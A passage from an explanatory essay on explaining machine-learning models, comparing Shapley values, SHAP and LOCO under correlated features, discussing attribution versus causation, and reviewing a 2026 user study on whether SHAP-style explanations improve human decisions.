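Correlation affects both measures. Suppose ten features with a variance of 1 are always equal, and the outcome is twice the first feature plus noise. Together, the features can explain a variance of 4, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.4, but each has a LOCO of 0 because the other nine carry the same information. A developer can therefore remove any one of them without losing predictive power, but not all ten. It is safer to drop one feature, refit the model and calculate LOCO again before dropping another.

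These Shapley values can also credit a feature that has no effect, as conditional attributions do. If the outcome is instead the sum of the other nine features plus noise, the explainable variance is 81, and the first feature gets a tenth of that, 8.1. The formula Verdinelli and Wasserman print for this case would give the feature 100, more than the total, which looks like an error but doesn't affect their point.

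Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient however strong the correlation, except for exact copies, where it is zero divided by zero. The result measures how strongly the outcome depends on a feature, but no longer how much accuracy we would lose by dropping it. They also tried to remove the effect of correlation completely, but the estimates then suffered from other errors, especially where data are sparse.

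In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) don't think that correlation always distorts importance scores. A house's floor area and number of rooms contain much of the same information, so it makes sense to give each less importance if we want to know what it adds to the other. The paper's minimal requirement is that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome once we know all the other features. Shapley values don't meet this requirement. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends only on the first, the second still gets 18 per cent of the importance.

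The direct way to test whether a neural network needs a feature is to retrain it without that feature, from several random starting points, and compare the errors on held-out data. SHAP values can help in choosing which features to remove first.

### What drives the outcome in the world?

If a network forecasts rain from umbrella sales, SHAP might give sales a large attribution. This would correctly describe the network, but selling fewer umbrellas wouldn't reduce the rain. An attribution explains the network's output, and the network may use any feature that helps it predict, even one that doesn't affect the outcome.

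Cickovic and Serafino tested how well attributions recover the features that generated a dataset. Their article, *Explainability in machine learning*, appeared in June 2026 on Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views. They simulated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, though most of the correlations were weak (the median absolute value was about 0.20). In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

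They trained four kinds of model, including a neural network, and explained each with SHAP and three other methods. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the ranking by the coefficients used to generate the data. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They repeated the whole procedure 500 times.

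With independent features, agreement was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, the median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten. The 0.3 to 0.8 range covers all four methods, not just SHAP.

The simulation compares attributions with the coefficients that generated the data, not with the fitted model. A model can put weight on a feature that doesn't affect the outcome and still predict well, as in the example of the identical genes. An attribution to such a feature would describe the model correctly, but it would count as an error in the simulation. So the fall in agreement could come from the explanation methods, the models they explain, or both.

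We can use the linear regressions to separate these. Their fitted coefficients are known, so we can calculate the correct interventional attributions and check SHAP against them. With 50,000 rows and mostly weak correlations, the fitted coefficients should also be close to the true ones, unless there is a lot of noise. Cickovic and Serafino don't report this comparison. Their results are a good reason not to read a SHAP ranking as a ranking of causes, but they are weak evidence that SHAP misdescribes the models.

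Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping correlated features, for example into credit behaviour and demographics, and reporting one explanation per group. This avoids splitting an attribution between features that are hard to distinguish in the data. They also suggest "what if" tests, which vary the inputs and record the outputs. Like SHAP, these tests show only how the model behaves, so a researcher who wants to know what would prevent a disease still needs an experiment or well-supported assumptions about its causes.

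### Why this decision rather than another?

Every SHAP attribution is part of a comparison, so SHAP seems best suited to this question. But Kumar and colleagues argue that it makes the wrong comparison for most people, who tend to ask "why?" when something unexpected happens. With the usual background, SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the output for any real case. If a model outputs 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject", and it accepts 15 per cent of applicants, the average is 0.15. No applicant gets 0.15, and a rejected applicant is unlikely to ask why they got 0 rather than 0.15.

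A background of real people with a different outcome, such as the counterfactual backgrounds of Albini and colleagues, gives a more natural comparison. But each attribution is still an average over all coalitions of the other features, and a model with 20 features has 524,288 of these. People explain things more selectively, usually giving only one or two reasons.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation. A species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. If someone asks why a beetle has longer wings than others, the temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, because long wings can't develop without the right temperature but can develop without one of the mutations if the beetle has the other.

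We can work out the Shapley values by letting the output be 1 for long wings and using a baseline with normal temperatures and no mutations:

| Beetle | Temperature | First mutation | Second mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mutations | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| First mutation only | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

For the beetle with both mutations, the temperature ranks first, as people would expect. For the beetle with one mutation, the two causes are tied. Readers can't tell from the numbers in either case that the temperature is necessary and that either mutation is enough alongside it, although this is easy to say in a sentence.

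For someone who wants a different decision, a single counterfactual case is often more useful than SHAP values. For example, "the bank would have accepted you with an income 4,000 euros higher" makes one comparison and specifies the change. SHAP doesn't produce statements like this, even with a background of accepted applicants.

Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of how people use these explanations at work. In a 2020 study by Kaur and others, many data scientists misunderstood what the SHAP library's output represented but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. At a company Passi and Jackson observed, managers judged a model useful because its most heavily weighted features matched their intuitions. When some features looked surprising, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not know. If people treat plausible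 results as confirmation and surprising ones as discoveries, they can never count an explanation as evidence against the model.

#### Do the explanations improve decisions?

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, tested this in 2026 with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. For each case they saw a model's risk score, usually along with a bar chart of the four largest feature attributions and a few short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

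The study compared eight ways of filling in absent features, and participants didn't know which one they were seeing. Some cases came without an explanation, for comparison. The results are odds ratios, so an accuracy result of 1.19 means that the odds of a correct decision were 19 per cent higher than without an explanation. The odds ratios for clarity are relative to the average explanation.

| Absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
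|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Interventional | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Real rows with chosen outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

None of the eight versions reliably improved participants' accuracy, but several made them more confident, especially the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline ones. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to trust a model too much.

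The study can't rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. The version with the highest odds ratio, 1.19, has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.7 would raise that to 87 per cent.

The clearest benefit was that the explanations were easier to understand. Participants most often rated explanations as clear when the calculation drew each absent feature separately, although this makes the inputs even less realistic than ordinary splicing does.

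The differences between the eight versions are harder to interpret because participants saw approximate attributions. The researchers trained neural networks to predict the attributions so that they could produce explanations within milliseconds. The approximate and reference calculations agreed on the top feature 90 per cent of the time for the zero baseline, 63 per cent for the conditional version and 53 per cent for the counterfactual one. The participants judged logistic regressions and tree ensembles, so the study is only indirect evidence about explanations of neural networks.

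Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether the usual automatic tests of explanations, such as removing the highest-ranked features, predict how people rate them. None of the tests was associated with higher ratings for clarity or confidence. Confidence ratings were lower for explanations that concentrated the credit on a few features, although many researchers assume such explanations are easier to use.
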